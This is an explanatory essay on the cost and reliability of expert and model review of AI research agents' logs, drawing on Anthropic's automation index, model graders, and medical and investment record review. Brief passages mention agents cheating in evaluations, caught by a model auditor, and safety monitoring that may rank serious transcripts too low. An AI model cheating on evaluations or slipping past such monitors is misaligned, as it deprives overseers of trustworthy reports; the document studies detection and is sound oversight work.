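Anthropic used Claude to read records on a much larger scale for its R&D Automation Index. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and compiled about 15,000 model-development tasks from them. It organised the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out this work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated the work was.

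The ratings use a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL3 the AI does large parts of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By this method, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August.

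The index measures how much of the work Claude does, so a badly chosen experiment counts as much as a good one if Claude ran it with little help. The model's ratings can also be wrong, because work records may leave out a person's contribution, such as a conversation in which someone rejected Claude's first plan. A second Claude model used as the rater could catch careless mistakes by the first, but the two may share assumptions about what counts as leading. Anthropic could check for this by taking a random sample of tasks and having the people who did them rate them without seeing Claude's answers.

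### When a summary decides what the expert sees

As a collection of transcripts grows, a model's first reading increasingly determines which ones people look at. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's safety monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. If the automated review ranks a serious case too low, nobody will see it through this channel.

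Summaries of a single log can have the same effect. A model might summarise the first day of the medical-questions project as "the agent tested worked explanations, found no improvement and moved on to prompt formats". This is accurate, but it leaves out the size of the test, so an expert who relies on it will probably give the decision a good grade. Summaries may also repeat the agent's mistakes. One participant who used Atlas for a week concluded from a chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, then saw in the decision tree that the agent had failed to get the intended dataset.

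Links from each statement in a summary to the log let an expert check what it says, but they don't lead to anything it omits. For that, the expert has to read random parts of the log without seeing the summary. The team can set this up as follows:

1. The model reads the whole log and lists the decisions it considers questionable, and the team keeps the list hidden.
2. The expert reads some randomly chosen decisions or stretches of the log, with enough earlier material to follow them, and grades what is there.
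3. The expert then sees the model's list and reads the passages it points to.
4. The team reports how many serious problems the expert found that were not on the list.

Reading before seeing the list matters because a second reader is most useful when they work independently. In breast screening, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that first readers detected 616 cancers in 99,013 mammograms. Second readers, who didn't know the first readers' verdicts, found another 82. They also called back 530 women who did not have cancer, so a team that adds independent readers should expect more false alarms to resolve.

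Random checks are much better at measuring a model's miss rate than at finding every miss. Suppose a log has 300 decisions, 10 of them seriously wrong, and the model flags 36 decisions, including 6 of the 10. An expert who reads a random 60 of the 264 unflagged decisions has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the four missed errors, and would find 0.9 of them on average. Over ten similar logs, the expert would find about nine missed errors, enough for a rough estimate of how many the model misses.

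If the expert reads 50 random unflagged decisions from a large collection and finds no errors, the true rate of missed errors is below about 6% with 95% confidence. In a collection of 90,000 decisions, that could still leave more than 5,000 errors undetected. Random checks also can't easily reveal an experiment that the agent should have run but didn't, so the expert still needs a list of essential experiments, written before reading any summary.

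## Hours and cost per trajectory

Even with good software, an expert needs hours to grade a long run, and the expert's time usually makes up most of the cost of a review. The cost per trajectory is:

cost = w × [k × (L + R + S) + A] + F/N

Here w is the hourly pay and k is the number of reviewers. Each reviewer spends L hours learning the question, R hours reading the log and S hours scoring decisions. A is the total time the reviewers spend on adjudication. F covers work shared across the trajectories, such as recruiting and training reviewers, writing the rubric and checking the quality of the grades. N is the number of trajectories.

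Suppose two reviewers each spend one hour learning the question, five hours reading the log, two hours scoring ten decisions and one hour settling disagreements. That makes 18 hours per trajectory. At $150 an hour, one trajectory costs $2,700 and thirty cost $81,000.

The shared costs matter most in small studies. If recruitment, training, the rubric and quality checks take another 80 hours at the same pay, they add $12,000. That is $400 per trajectory in a study of thirty, but $4,000 per trajectory in a study of three, which is more than the reviewing itself costs. Writing a separate rubric for every question can cost even more, since each PaperBench rubric took several weeks to write.

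### Documented hours and pay

The $150 hourly rate is probably somewhat high. Jaffe and Sherburn put the salary of their experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at $119 an hour. They paid the experts for research rather than reviewing, but at that rate the 18 hours for one trajectory would cost $2,142, and thirty trajectories would cost $64,260.

Most published figures for reading time are rough. Researchers told Suh and colleagues that they need between 30 minutes and more than two hours to make sense of a run, but they were estimating from memory, and the runs were on their own questions. Kirgis and colleagues say only that in-depth grading takes "days on the review", which is why they studied just two papers. Their figure of "a few hours" for a conference reviewer is not a measurement either. They estimate that their team spent more than a hundred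 hours on the logs, which is more than 20 hours per run if that covers all five runs.

Averages over completed annotations are closer to measurements, but they come from easier work. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three experts compared pairs of plans and programs for evaluating agents, and could consult the agents' code and execution traces. They averaged 68 minutes per case, after two hours of training that included five practice cases. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators checked errors that a model had flagged in agents' trajectories, which took about 20 minutes per trajectory on one benchmark and 30 on another.

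*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that labelling 2,458 rubric items took about 500 hours of skilled work. Two groups labelled every item, and the researchers rechecked the disagreements. That works out to about 12 minutes per item, or roughly 6 minutes per label. The items were yes-or-no questions with checkable answers. Grading a research decision from 0 to 3 and explaining the grade would probably take longer.

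Contractors' figures need particular care. *AgentHorizon* (2026) gives its vendor's figure of exactly 4 hours per task, or 3,400 hours for 850 recordings of people using computers. The recordings total 166 hours, so the vendor reported about 20 hours of work per hour of recording. Much of that work presumably went into designing tasks, and exactly 4 hours per task looks more like an estimate than a timed average.

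Learning the background to a research question can take longer than reading the log. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before they started a task. A reviewer from outside the field may need about as much time, but only once for all the logs on the same question.

Based on these figures, the cost of reviewing one trajectory varies widely. At $119 an hour, two reviewers who already know the question would cost $1,190 if each spent two hours reading, two scoring and one adjudicating. Two newcomers would cost $9,282 if each needed 16 hours of background reading and 20 hours with the log, plus the same three hours for scoring and adjudication.

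### The cost of the agent's own run

The illustrative $2,700 review costs more than twice as much as the model calls in the run it examines. Each main run in the shadow evaluations used about $1,200 of model calls, plus rented processors. In TasteVal, a run by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the coding agent and the processor, so the same review would cost almost ten times as much as the run.

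Jaffe and Sherburn also report that having an expert direct the same research cost $9,123 per run on average. A review by two newcomers to the field could therefore cost as much as paying an expert to do the project. Such a review may still be worthwhile for learning about the agent, but it would be a poor way to check work that someone only wants to use.

AI reviews of the finished paper are far cheaper. Kirgis and colleagues gave each of their agents one $60 credit for a commercial reviewing tool, but the tool reviews only the paper, not the log.

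### How to spend 200 expert hours

Suppose a team has 200 expert hours to estimate an agent's average score on a scale from 0 to 3. It can hire more reviewers for each trajectory, review more trajectories or grade fewer decisions in each one. If n trajectories each have k reviewers whose errors are independent, then:

standard error = √[(V_run + V_review/k) / n]

V_run is the variance in the true quality of the agent's runs, and V_review is the variance of one reviewer's error. If reviewing is the only cost, a fixed budget covers a fixed number of reviews, n × k, where n is the number of trajectories and k is the number of reviewers for each. Adding reviewers per trajectory then means reviewing fewer trajectories. This increases the error from differences between runs and leaves the error from reviewers unchanged, so one reviewer per trajectory is always best for estimating an average.

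The answer can change if each trajectory has a fixed cost of its own. Suppose that an expert needs four hours to choose the decision points and cut the record before each one, and that each reviewer then needs eight hours. The team averages its grades, so it doesn't need adjudication. With 200 hours, it can afford 16 trajectories with one reviewer each, 10 with two or 7 with three. This table gives the standard error of the agent's average score:

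| V_run | V_review | Reliability of one reviewer | 1 reviewer, 16 trajectories | 2 reviewers, 10 trajectories | 3 reviewers, 7 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

More trajectories are better when runs differ a lot, even if reviewers are only moderately reliable. A second reviewer helps slightly when the runs are similar and the reviewers are unreliable. The best number of reviewers is roughly:

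k = √[(fixed hours per trajectory / hours per review) × (V_review / V_run)]

For the last row, this gives √(4/8 × 0.36/0.09) = 1.4 reviewers per run. The best number is higher when runs are more expensive. If the team also has to pay $1,200 for each run, equivalent to another eight hours of expert time at $150 an hour, it rises to 2.4.

Grading fewer decisions saves little time unless reviewers also read less of the log. Suppose grading five decisions instead of ten saves one hour of scoring per trajectory and raises V_review from 0.36 to 0.46. With V_run at 0.36, the team can now review 18 trajectories instead of 16, but the standard error stays at 0.21. If reviewers can also skip half of the log, saving another two and a half hours per trajectory, the team can review 23 trajectories and the standard error falls to 0.19.

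The trajectories should also cover several research questions. In TasteVal, models' performance relative to the experts' often varied by orders of magnitude between tasks, and the choice of tasks accounted for most of the uncertainty. Ten runs on one question would be weak evidence of how the agent does on others. But each new question requires its own background reading and rubric, and Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each of their tasks took 30 hours to design and build.

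A team that needs a dependable grade for each individual project should assign more reviewers to fewer projects, or improve the rubric first. If one reviewer has a reliability of 0.2, their grade for a single project is nearly useless, and adding a second such reviewer raises the reliability only to 0.33 by the Spearman-Brown formula.

### Cheaper designs

The team could also save money by giving up part of the full review. These illustrative budgets cover thirty trajectories at $150 an hour and leave out shared costs, preparing the records and the fees for running models:

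| Design | Expert hours | Cost | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers read every log and adjudicate | 540 | $81,000 | |
| One reviewer reads every log, and a second reads a random six | 300 | $45,000 | A second opinion on 24 logs |
| Two reviewers grade five decisions per log and read half of it | 300 | $45,000 | Most omissions, and a view of the agent's strategy |
| A model grades every log, and one expert grades a random ten | 80 | $12,000 | A dependable grade for each log |
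| A model flags passages, and an expert spends two hours per log on them | 60 | $9,000 | Errors that the model misses |

Having two reviewers grade only a random subset of the logs still gives an estimate of how closely reviewers agree. The six logs have to be chosen at random, because reviewers would probably disagree more on logs picked for their difficulty. Six logs with ten decisions each give sixty pairs of grades, which is enough for a rough estimate, although grades from the same log aren't independent.

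Reviewers who are given a sample of decision points may still be able to judge them without reading everything, since the newcomers in the study by Sun and colleagues usually picked the better plan with an AI assistant's help. But the sample should always include the most consequential decisions, since a random five decisions out of ten would miss the one serious error in the medical-questions project half the time.

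**Screening by a model** works best for faults that an expert can quickly confirm. In TasteVal, an auditor based on Claude Opus 5.5 read every run's transcripts and logs for signs of cheating, and Jaffe and Sherburn checked by hand each submission it flagged. Their check removes false alarms but can't reveal cheating the auditor missed. *Counsel* has a similar gap, because it includes only trajectories in which a judge model had marked at least one error. Both would need random checks of what the models didn't flag.

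**A calibrated model grader** uses a few expert grades to correct the average of many cheap ones:

corrected average = model's average on all logs + (experts' average − model's average) on the logs both graded

Suppose an agent has produced 100 logs and the model gives them an average grade of 2.1. Experts grade a random 20 of them without seeing the model's grades. On those 20, the experts average 1.7 and the model averages 2.0, so the corrected average for all 100 is 2.1 + (1.7 − 2.0) = 1.8.

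If experts' grades have a standard deviation of 0.85 across logs, the average of their 20 grades alone would estimate the average for all 100 logs with a standard error of 0.17. If the gaps between the experts' grades and the model's have a standard deviation of 0.5, the corrected average has a standard error of 0.10. Experts working alone would have to grade about 42 logs to match that, so using the model saves 22 reviews, or 176 hours. Using the model saves nothing if the gaps vary as much as the experts' grades do. The correction can also be wrong for a new agent if its writing raises or lowers the model's grades more than the experts', so the team should repeat the calibration for each agent.

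*DRBench Pro* (2026) tests agents that write research reports. Its model judge cost about $0.27 per report, or $629 for 2,304 reports. To check the judge, people labelled 3,695 rubric items, with two labels for each and a third annotator to settle disagreements. The items came from only 12 reports, each in a different field, so they can't show whether the judge is too lenient in one field.

### RAND's test of model graders

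*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, tested five ways of using a model as a grader, with five models and four sets of work that experts had already graded. The simplest method gives the model the experts' rubric and asks for a grade in a single call. The others have a model rewrite the rubric in more detail, grade each item separately, split the rubric into weighted criteria, or automatically search for better instructions.

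Their measure of error is the average gap between the model's grade and the experts', as a fraction of the scale. These are the results for GPT-4.1 with the simplest method:

| Work | Error of GPT-4.1 | Error of non-expert people |
|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.159 |
| Answers to biology questions | 0.120 | 0.187 |
| Responses to harmful requests | 0.098 | not tested |
| Logs of agents ordering DNA | 0.038 | not tested |

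The simplest method was usually the most accurate or close to it. The last set is the most relevant here because the model graded 70 agent logs, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. An error of 0.038 is less than a quarter of a point on the experts' scale from 0 to 6. When GPT-4.1 graded item by item, its error was 0.086.

That result is impressive, but the rubric measured how far the agent had got with a set task, which is much easier to see in a log than whether it chose a sensible experiment. Only one biologist graded each log, so nobody knows how much two experts would have disagreed. The average error can also look low if most logs deserve similar grades. With automatically optimised instructions, four of the five models had the same error, 0.188, which is what would happen if all four gave every log the same grade.

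The evidence from the comparison with people is weaker. Three non-experts graded each set. On the biology answers, the model's lead shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant after Dev and colleagues adjusted for differences between graders. On the essays, the model's 3-point lead was significant, but they calculated that the pilot was too small to reliably detect a difference of that size.

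Grading with a model can be much cheaper than grading by hand. A non-expert took five hours to grade 47 essays and cost $300, while GPT-4.1 took ten seconds and cost $0.19. At the pay that one crowdwork platform recommends, including its fee, the person would still cost about 400 times as much as the model. Dev and colleagues point out that these figures assume expert grades already exist to check the model against, but for research judgment, collecting those grades is the main expense.

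All five models in the RAND tests are now old, but Peng and colleagues tested newer ones on coding agents' logs, which averaged 49,400 tokens. The best, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%, the average of its accuracy on items the agent had met and on items it hadn't. Human annotators scored 90.5%, though their labels had helped to decide the right answers. Models would probably be less accurate at grading research decisions, because Peng and colleagues had removed items that required subjective judgment and because research logs can be much longer. The 13 million tokens from the run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed are about 260 times the average length of the coding logs.

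Some ways to save money on a model grader also make it less accurate. When Peng and colleagues asked about four or five items in one call, every model they tested did worse on the coding logs, often by more than 10 points. Asking about one item at a time and taking the majority of three to five answers worked better, but further answers added little because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. On the coding logs, however, the errors of three leading models overlapped by only about 21% on average, so a team could have two of them grade each decision and send their disagreements to an expert.

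## Record review in medicine and finance

Hospitals had to limit the time experts spent reading records long before AI agents existed. In the 1970s, researchers in California went through more than 20,000 hospital records to find injuries caused by medical care, and doctors still grade their colleagues' past decisions from records. Investment firms also review past decisions, and they have an advantage over hospitals because they can use share prices to see what would have happened if a manager had sold a different stock.

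Medical reviewers work in two ways. In *implicit review*, an expert reads the record and judges the care using their own knowledge and experience. In *explicit review*, the reviewer checks the record against fixed criteria, such as whether staff measured a breathless patient's oxygen level. Either method can be applied to a single decision or to a patient's whole stay, although medical researchers often call implicit review "holistic". The choice between implicit and explicit review is therefore separate from whether to score an AI agent's individual decisions or its whole project.

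### The Harvard Medical Practice Study

The Harvard Medical Practice Study estimated how often medical care injured patients in New York State in 1984 and how often negligence caused those injuries. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) defined an *adverse event* as an injury that was caused by medical care rather than by the disease, and that prolonged the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. It defined negligence as care below the standard expected of physicians in their community.

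The study saved doctors' time by working in two stages. Nurses and medical-records analysts first screened records from 51 hospitals against a list of warning signs. Two physicians then independently read each record that the screeners had flagged.

| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| Nurses and analysts screened | 30,195 |
| Screeners flagged | 7,817 |
| Physicians reviewed | 7,743 |
| Physicians found an adverse event | 1,278 |
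| Physicians found an adverse event due to negligence | 306 |

The physicians rated their confidence in each judgment on a six-point scale, and a finding counted if their average rating was at least 4. When they disagreed about whether an adverse event had occurred, a supervising physician made the decision.

Doctors had to read only about a quarter of the records. Supervisors rescreened 1% of all the records and found that the original screeners had caught 89% of those that should have been flagged. But doctors didn't read the unflagged records, so this figure can't show how many injuries were in records with no warning signs. The same problem arises when a model screens AI agents' logs and experts read only the logs it flags.

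The physicians had to decide whether care had caused an injury before they considered whether anyone was at fault. In one example, a patient had a stroke during a heart examination that doctors had good reason to order and carried out properly, so it was an adverse event without negligence. In another, a physician reassured a man with rectal bleeding after only a limited examination, and 22 months later he had colon cancer that had spread. The reviewers blamed negligence, because a proper examination might have found the cancer while it was still curable. A grading form for agents with separate fields for the decision and its result makes the same distinction.

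To measure reliability, a second team reviewed 318 of the flagged records without relying on the first team's verdicts:

| | Adverse event | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviews found it | 35 | 4 |
| Only one review found it | 34 | 21 |
| Neither review found it | 249 | 293 |
| Agreement | 89% | 93% |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.24 |

The two teams of doctors agreed fairly well about whether care had injured the patient but poorly about whether it was negligent. One team found negligence in 13 records and the other in 16, but only four records were on both lists. The teams therefore reported similar rates of negligence while mostly disagreeing about which patients had received poor care. Likewise, an estimate of how often an agent makes bad decisions may be usable even when the verdict on any one decision isn't. However, both teams had the same training and could have shared a bias, so the similar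 rates don't show that either rate is right.

Some of the disagreement came from the cut-off. Kappa rose to 0.49 when Brennan and colleagues counted any evidence of negligence, instead of requiring the reviewers to think negligence more likely than not. It therefore makes sense to keep reviewers' full ratings rather than reduce them to "sound" and "unsound".

The study's results could also reflect outcome bias. Physicians blamed negligence for 22% of the injuries that healed within a month and 51% of those that led to death. Negligent care may well do more harm than careful care that goes wrong, but the reviewers also knew how each patient had fared, and the Harvard figures can't separate the effect of negligence from the effect of knowing the outcome. Caplan's anaesthesia reviewers judged identical care more harshly when the injury was permanent.

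The study looked only for negligence that led to injury, so it couldn't count careless treatment that did no harm. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge this and add that hospital records are probably a poor source of information about such cases. A review of only an agent's failed projects would similarly miss mistakes in projects that succeeded anyway, although the logs do record those mistakes.

### How the count of preventable deaths depends on the reviewer

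*Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (1996) is a larger comparison, apparently based on the same New York records, in which 127 physicians reviewed 7,533 records in pairs. In 12.9% of cases, the two physicians disagreed completely about whether an adverse event had occurred, and both found one in only 10%. The share of records in which a physician found at least slight evidence of an adverse event ranged from 9.9% to 43.7%, even after adjustment for the records each physician had read.

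The reviewers agreed most about infected wounds and least about failures to diagnose or treat. An infection leaves direct evidence in the record, but a reviewer has to think of what the doctor should have done to notice a missing treatment. Reviewers of research agents probably face the same difficulty with experiments the agents never ran.

*Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors* (Hayward and Hofer, 2001) examined how these differences affect a count of preventable deaths. Reviewers judged 111 deaths at seven hospitals for US military veterans. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the reviewers' answers implied that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, but the reviewers rated only 6% as "probably or definitely preventable". Almost every time one reviewer attributed a death to an error,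 most of the other reviewers disagreed. Hayward and Hofer estimated that with optimal care only 0.5% of the patients would have lived at least three more months in good health.

Random mistakes by reviewers can produce this pattern when real errors are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 deaths were truly preventable. A reviewer recognises 60% of those 20 and wrongly blames an error for 5% of the other 980:

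deaths called preventable = 0.6 × 20 + 0.05 × 980 = 12 + 49 = 61

The reviewer flags 61 of 1,000 records, a rate of 6.1%, which is about three times the true rate of 2%. A second, equally accurate reviewer whose mistakes were independent would confirm only about 10 of the 61. Similarly, if an agent's decisions are mostly sound, most of the "errors" a single reader finds in its log might be false alarms.

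Lucian Leape, who worked on the Harvard study and on a 1999 report about deaths from medical errors, told reporters that the study's sample was too small and its statistics tortured. A commentary from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF 2001) suggested that the reviewers might have wanted to show that things weren't as bad as the published figures implied. Those figures were famous by then, but the commentary claimed that most physicians didn't believe them. It also pointed out that 6% was close to the Harvard study's 8%. People who review AI agents may also hope for a particular answer, and it would help if they stated their expectations before they started.

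Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, later reanalysed the 383 reviews of these deaths along with 653 reviews of 191 deaths in Britain. They divided the variation in ratings on a five-point scale into three parts:

| Source of variation | British reviews | US reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between the deaths | 27% | 23% |
| Some reviewers being harsher than others | 14% | 17% |
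| Everything else, including chance | 58% | 60% |

The reliability of a single review was therefore about 0.25, similar to the estimates for reviews of machine learning papers. At that level, judging one death with a reliability of 0.8 would take 12 independent reviews. Asking reviewers for a percentage from 0 to 100 instead of a rating from 1 to 5 made almost no difference. A finer scale would probably help just as little with grading research decisions, since rounding doesn't cause the disagreement.

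After Manaseki-Holland and colleagues removed the estimated effects of reviewer harshness and chance, they found almost no deaths that a typical reviewer would call more likely preventable than not. They conclude that reviewers should judge how good the care was instead of estimating whether a death was preventable, because people are bad at judging what would have happened otherwise. This advice also applies to reviewing research agents' logs, since a reviewer can rarely know how an abandoned idea would have turned out.

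Other studies have found similar reliability. *Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2019) collected 23 studies, in which kappa for whether a death was preventable ranged from 0.10 to 0.50. It lists the original Hayward and Hofer study at 0.34, somewhat above the figure from the reanalysis. In the largest national review of this kind in England, *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, reviewers had training, a standard form and access to expert advice. Reliability was still only moderate, so these sensible precautions did not make one doctor's judgment dependable.

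### Expert judgment against fixed criteria

*Comparison of case note review methods for evaluating quality and safety* (Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues, 2010) tested the expectation that explicit criteria make reviewers agree more. At nine randomly selected English hospitals, 38 trained staff reviewed 684 patients' records, usually with several people reviewing each record. They used a holistic method, with a score and written comments, and a criterion-based method that checked for evidence-based elements of care. The reviewers were doctors, nurses and other clinically trained staff, and audit staff without clinical training.

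Fixed criteria made reviewers' scores more reliable. When people with the same type of job reviewed the same record, the intraclass correlation was 0.61 to 0.88 for criterion-based scores and 0.46 to 0.52 for holistic scores. When people with different types of job rated the overall care, the correlation was only 0.24 to 0.43.

Some of the low agreement may come from reviewers grading different things. In their written comments, audit staff mostly repeated facts from the record, nurses commented mainly on how staff had delivered the care, and doctors made more explicit judgments about its technical quality. A panel that reviews a research agent could have the same trouble if it mixes statisticians, engineers and subject specialists. Measuring agreement within each group as well as across the whole panel would show whether this was happening.

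Higher reliability didn't make the criteria more useful for distinguishing between hospitals. In a second part of the study, doctors reviewed the records of 1,565 people with heart failure or chronic lung disease at 20 hospitals. Criterion-based scores were high nearly everywhere, while holistic scores varied more. A checklist of basic good practice for research agents might have the same problem. If nearly every agent keeps separate test data and reports its sample sizes, reviewers will agree almost perfectly about those items and learn little about which agent has better judgment.

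Both kinds of score had at most a limited correlation with hospital outcomes such as death rates. Hutchinson and colleagues suspect that outcome figures for a whole hospital are too crude to reflect the care described in individual records, and they note that patients can do badly after excellent care. Their explanation is plausible, but the correlation would also be limited if the scores measured quality poorly, so the comparison can't establish that either method is valid.

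Hutchinson and colleagues recommend combining the two methods. Audit staff used the criteria consistently, but the researchers considered the information from doctors more valuable, so the study does not support replacing experts with cheaper staff. A research team could similarly have software or less specialised staff check fixed criteria and keep its experts for decisions that require an argument.

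### Structured judgement review

British hospitals now use *structured judgement review*, mostly to examine the care of patients who died. It is still implicit review, since doctors and other trained clinicians rely on their own standards, but they must explain their reasoning. The reviewer divides the hospital stay into phases, such as admission and the first day, ongoing care, any operation, and end-of-life care. For each phase that applies, and then for the care overall, the reviewer writes a short judgment and gives a score from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Hutchinson (2013) tested a method of this kind, combining comments and scores, on 1,566 patients' records.

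The comments have to contain a judgment, such as "the antibiotics started far too late for a patient this ill," rather than only a fact, such as "the antibiotics started at 6 p.m." The hospital can then see what was wrong, and another doctor can dispute the judgment.

The hypothetical medical-questions project could have a review of the same form:

| Stage | Score | Reviewer's judgment |
|---|---|---|
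| Choosing an idea | 4 | Worked explanations were a sensible first idea, and the agent set aside separate test questions. |
| Testing the idea | 1 | The test was far too small, and the agent gave up the idea with more than five days left. |
| Work on prompts | 4 | The agent found a bug, repeated the comparison and checked the best format on fresh questions. |
| Writing the paper | 2 | The paper should have mentioned worked explanations and the inconclusive test. |
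| Overall | 2 | Careful later work didn't make up for losing the most promising idea so early. |

Scoring by stage is a useful compromise between scoring every decision and giving the project one grade. Reviewers don't have to agree on where each decision begins. For example, one reviewer may blame the size of the test and another the choice to drop the idea, but both will lower the same score. The bad stage also stays visible, whereas the mean of ten decision grades nearly hid it. The main difficulty is that research stages don't always happen in order. An agent may return to an old idea on day five, so the team has to agree on each log's stages before reviewers score them.

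Reviewers still disagree when they write structured comments, though the comments make their disagreements easier to understand. According to Te (2022), the UK requires hospitals to review case notes, but clinicians reading the same notes still disagree to a moderate or high degree about the overall quality of care, for unknown reasons.

### Written reasons before a trade

Managers at investment firms often write down their reasons for a purchase before making it. A useful note covers why the shares should do well, how long that should take, and what would make the manager sell. Months later, a colleague compares the note with what happened.

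In an invented example, a manager buys shares in a shoe company at $40. She writes a note saying that a new factory should raise the company's profit margin from 8% to 11% within two years, and that she will sell if the margin is still below 9% after eighteen months. A year later, the margin hasn't moved, but a rival offers to buy the company and the share price jumps to $60, a gain of 50%. Without the note, she could easily persuade herself and her colleagues that she had seen the takeover coming.

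Agents can also register their plans, as Kanke's did, and it would be useful to include a counterpart to the rule for selling. In the medical-questions project, the agent could write at the start that it will drop worked explanations only if a test with at least 2,300 questions per model puts the gain below 1 point. Giving up after 200 questions would then break its own rule, and a reviewer could see this without knowing whether explanations work. The agent should still be free to change the rule, as long as it records the new evidence behind the change.

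Writing down the reasons for an investment doesn't prevent bias in the grade if the reviewer already knows the return. *Good decision vs. good results* (König-Kersting, Pollmann and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments in which one person made a risky investment on behalf of another. The second person knew the investor's exact strategy, so the outcome, which depended on chance, gave no further information about the decision. The outcome still strongly affected how people rated the investor and how much they chose to pay. This matches Baron and Hershey's results with gambles, so a firm should have someone grade the note before the return is known.

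### Comparing sales with random sales

Investment researchers can also assess a decision without asking anyone's opinion. After a manager sells a stock, the researchers can compare its later price changes with those of the other stocks the manager could have sold.

Suppose a manager owns five stocks and sells one, which then rises by 12% over the next year. The other four rise by 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, or 7% on average. Selling one of those four at random would have given up an average gain of 7% instead of 12%, so the manager's choice was 5 percentage points worse than a random sale. If the other four had risen by 15% on average, the same sale would have been 3 points better than random, even though the stock sold rose by 12%. The comparison removes the luck of a rising or falling market, which affects all five stocks.

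In *Selling Fast and Buying Slow*, Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues (2023) studied professional investors' trades in 783 portfolios worth $573 million on average. The data covered 2 million sales and 2.4 million purchases between 2000 and 2016, according to Chicago Booth's *Money Managers*. The managers showed clear skill in buying, but their sales did substantially worse than random ones. Summarizing a 2018 draft of the paper, LeCompte reports that over one year, stocks the managers bought did 0.60% better than stocks they already held, but stocks they sold did 1.00% better than those they kept. The final paper's estimates may differ.

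Buying and selling are similar decisions that portfolio managers make about equally often, and both affect performance. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues think managers do worse at selling because they give it less attention. The evidence suggests that managers think hard about what to buy but rely on costly rules of thumb when they sell.

An agent that drops an idea is loosely like a manager who sells a stock. The agents in the shadow evaluations began with reasonable ideas and abandoned them after small tests, which resembles the managers' weakness, though agents may fail for different reasons. The comparison is still a good argument for reporting grades for starting and stopping separately, since an average of the two would have hidden the managers' problem.

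Unlike expert review, the random benchmark measures a sale only by later returns. A manager might have a good reason to sell a strong stock, such as when it had grown to half of the portfolio and one piece of bad news could ruin the fund. The benchmark also needs a large number of sales for luck to even out.

### Conditions that research shares and lacks

Whether a practice from medicine or finance works for research agents depends on the conditions it relies on:

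| Condition | Medicine | Finance | Research agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed standard | Guidelines for many common illnesses | Few rules about which stock to choose | Rules for sound tests, but not for choosing directions |
| Many similar cases | Thousands of patients with the same illness | Millions of trades | Few projects, often on very different questions |
| A known rate of success | Known for many treatments | Price data for every stock | Usually unknown |
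| A complete record | Only what staff wrote down | Every trade, but often not the reason | Nearly every action, with the agent's stated reasons |
| A chance to rerun the decision | None | Not needed, since prices show the alternatives | Possible, at a cost |

A doctor who reviews the treatment of heart failure can check it against the guidelines of the time. Reviewers of an agent's log can also use fixed criteria for the parts of research that have similar rules, such as whether a test was large enough or whether the agent reported its negative results. Fixed criteria don't suit the choice of a research direction, because a list of approved choices would only record its author's taste. Even with a professional standard, doctors' agreement on negligence reached a kappa of just 0.24. Experts who judge research directions should expect to agree no better, so they need several reviewers and written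 reasons for each important grade.

Medical researchers can use similar cases to adjust for difficulty. In the Harvard study, three doctors rated 470 groups of diagnoses by patients' risk of an adverse event. The actual rate of adverse events rose from 1.8% in the lowest of four risk categories to 7.1% in the highest. But the share of adverse events that reviewers blamed on negligence stayed between 23% and 30%, with no clear trend. Brennan and colleagues had expected this because their reviewers considered the risks of each illness when judging care.

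Reviewers of agents' logs could try the same check by having experts rate each research question in advance for how likely a competent researcher would be to fail at it. If grades for judgment were much lower on the hardest questions, the reviewers might be penalising agents for failing. Lower grades would only be a warning, since agents may in fact make worse decisions when a question is hard. Similar grades across all levels of difficulty wouldn't prove that reviewers had allowed for difficulty either, because unreliable grades make real differences harder to see.

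In 2015, the British government planned to rank English hospitals on avoidable deaths using 2,000 case reviews a year. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, argued that the method was unsuitable for classifying hospitals' performance. In their later review, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues estimate that reliably telling hospitals apart could take 200 to 300 reviews per hospital, so 2,000 reviews would be enough for only 7 to 10 hospitals. The estimate comes from a single study, and fewer reviews might be enough for agents if they differ more than hospitals do, but a ranking based on only a few expert reviews per agent would deserve little trust.

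A reviewer can't tell how much a failure should count against an agent without knowing the rate of success. In medicine this rate often comes from earlier patients, and in the random-sale benchmark it comes from the stocks that the manager kept. In research it usually has to come from new experiments, such as Kanke's runs of every experiment that the agents proposed.

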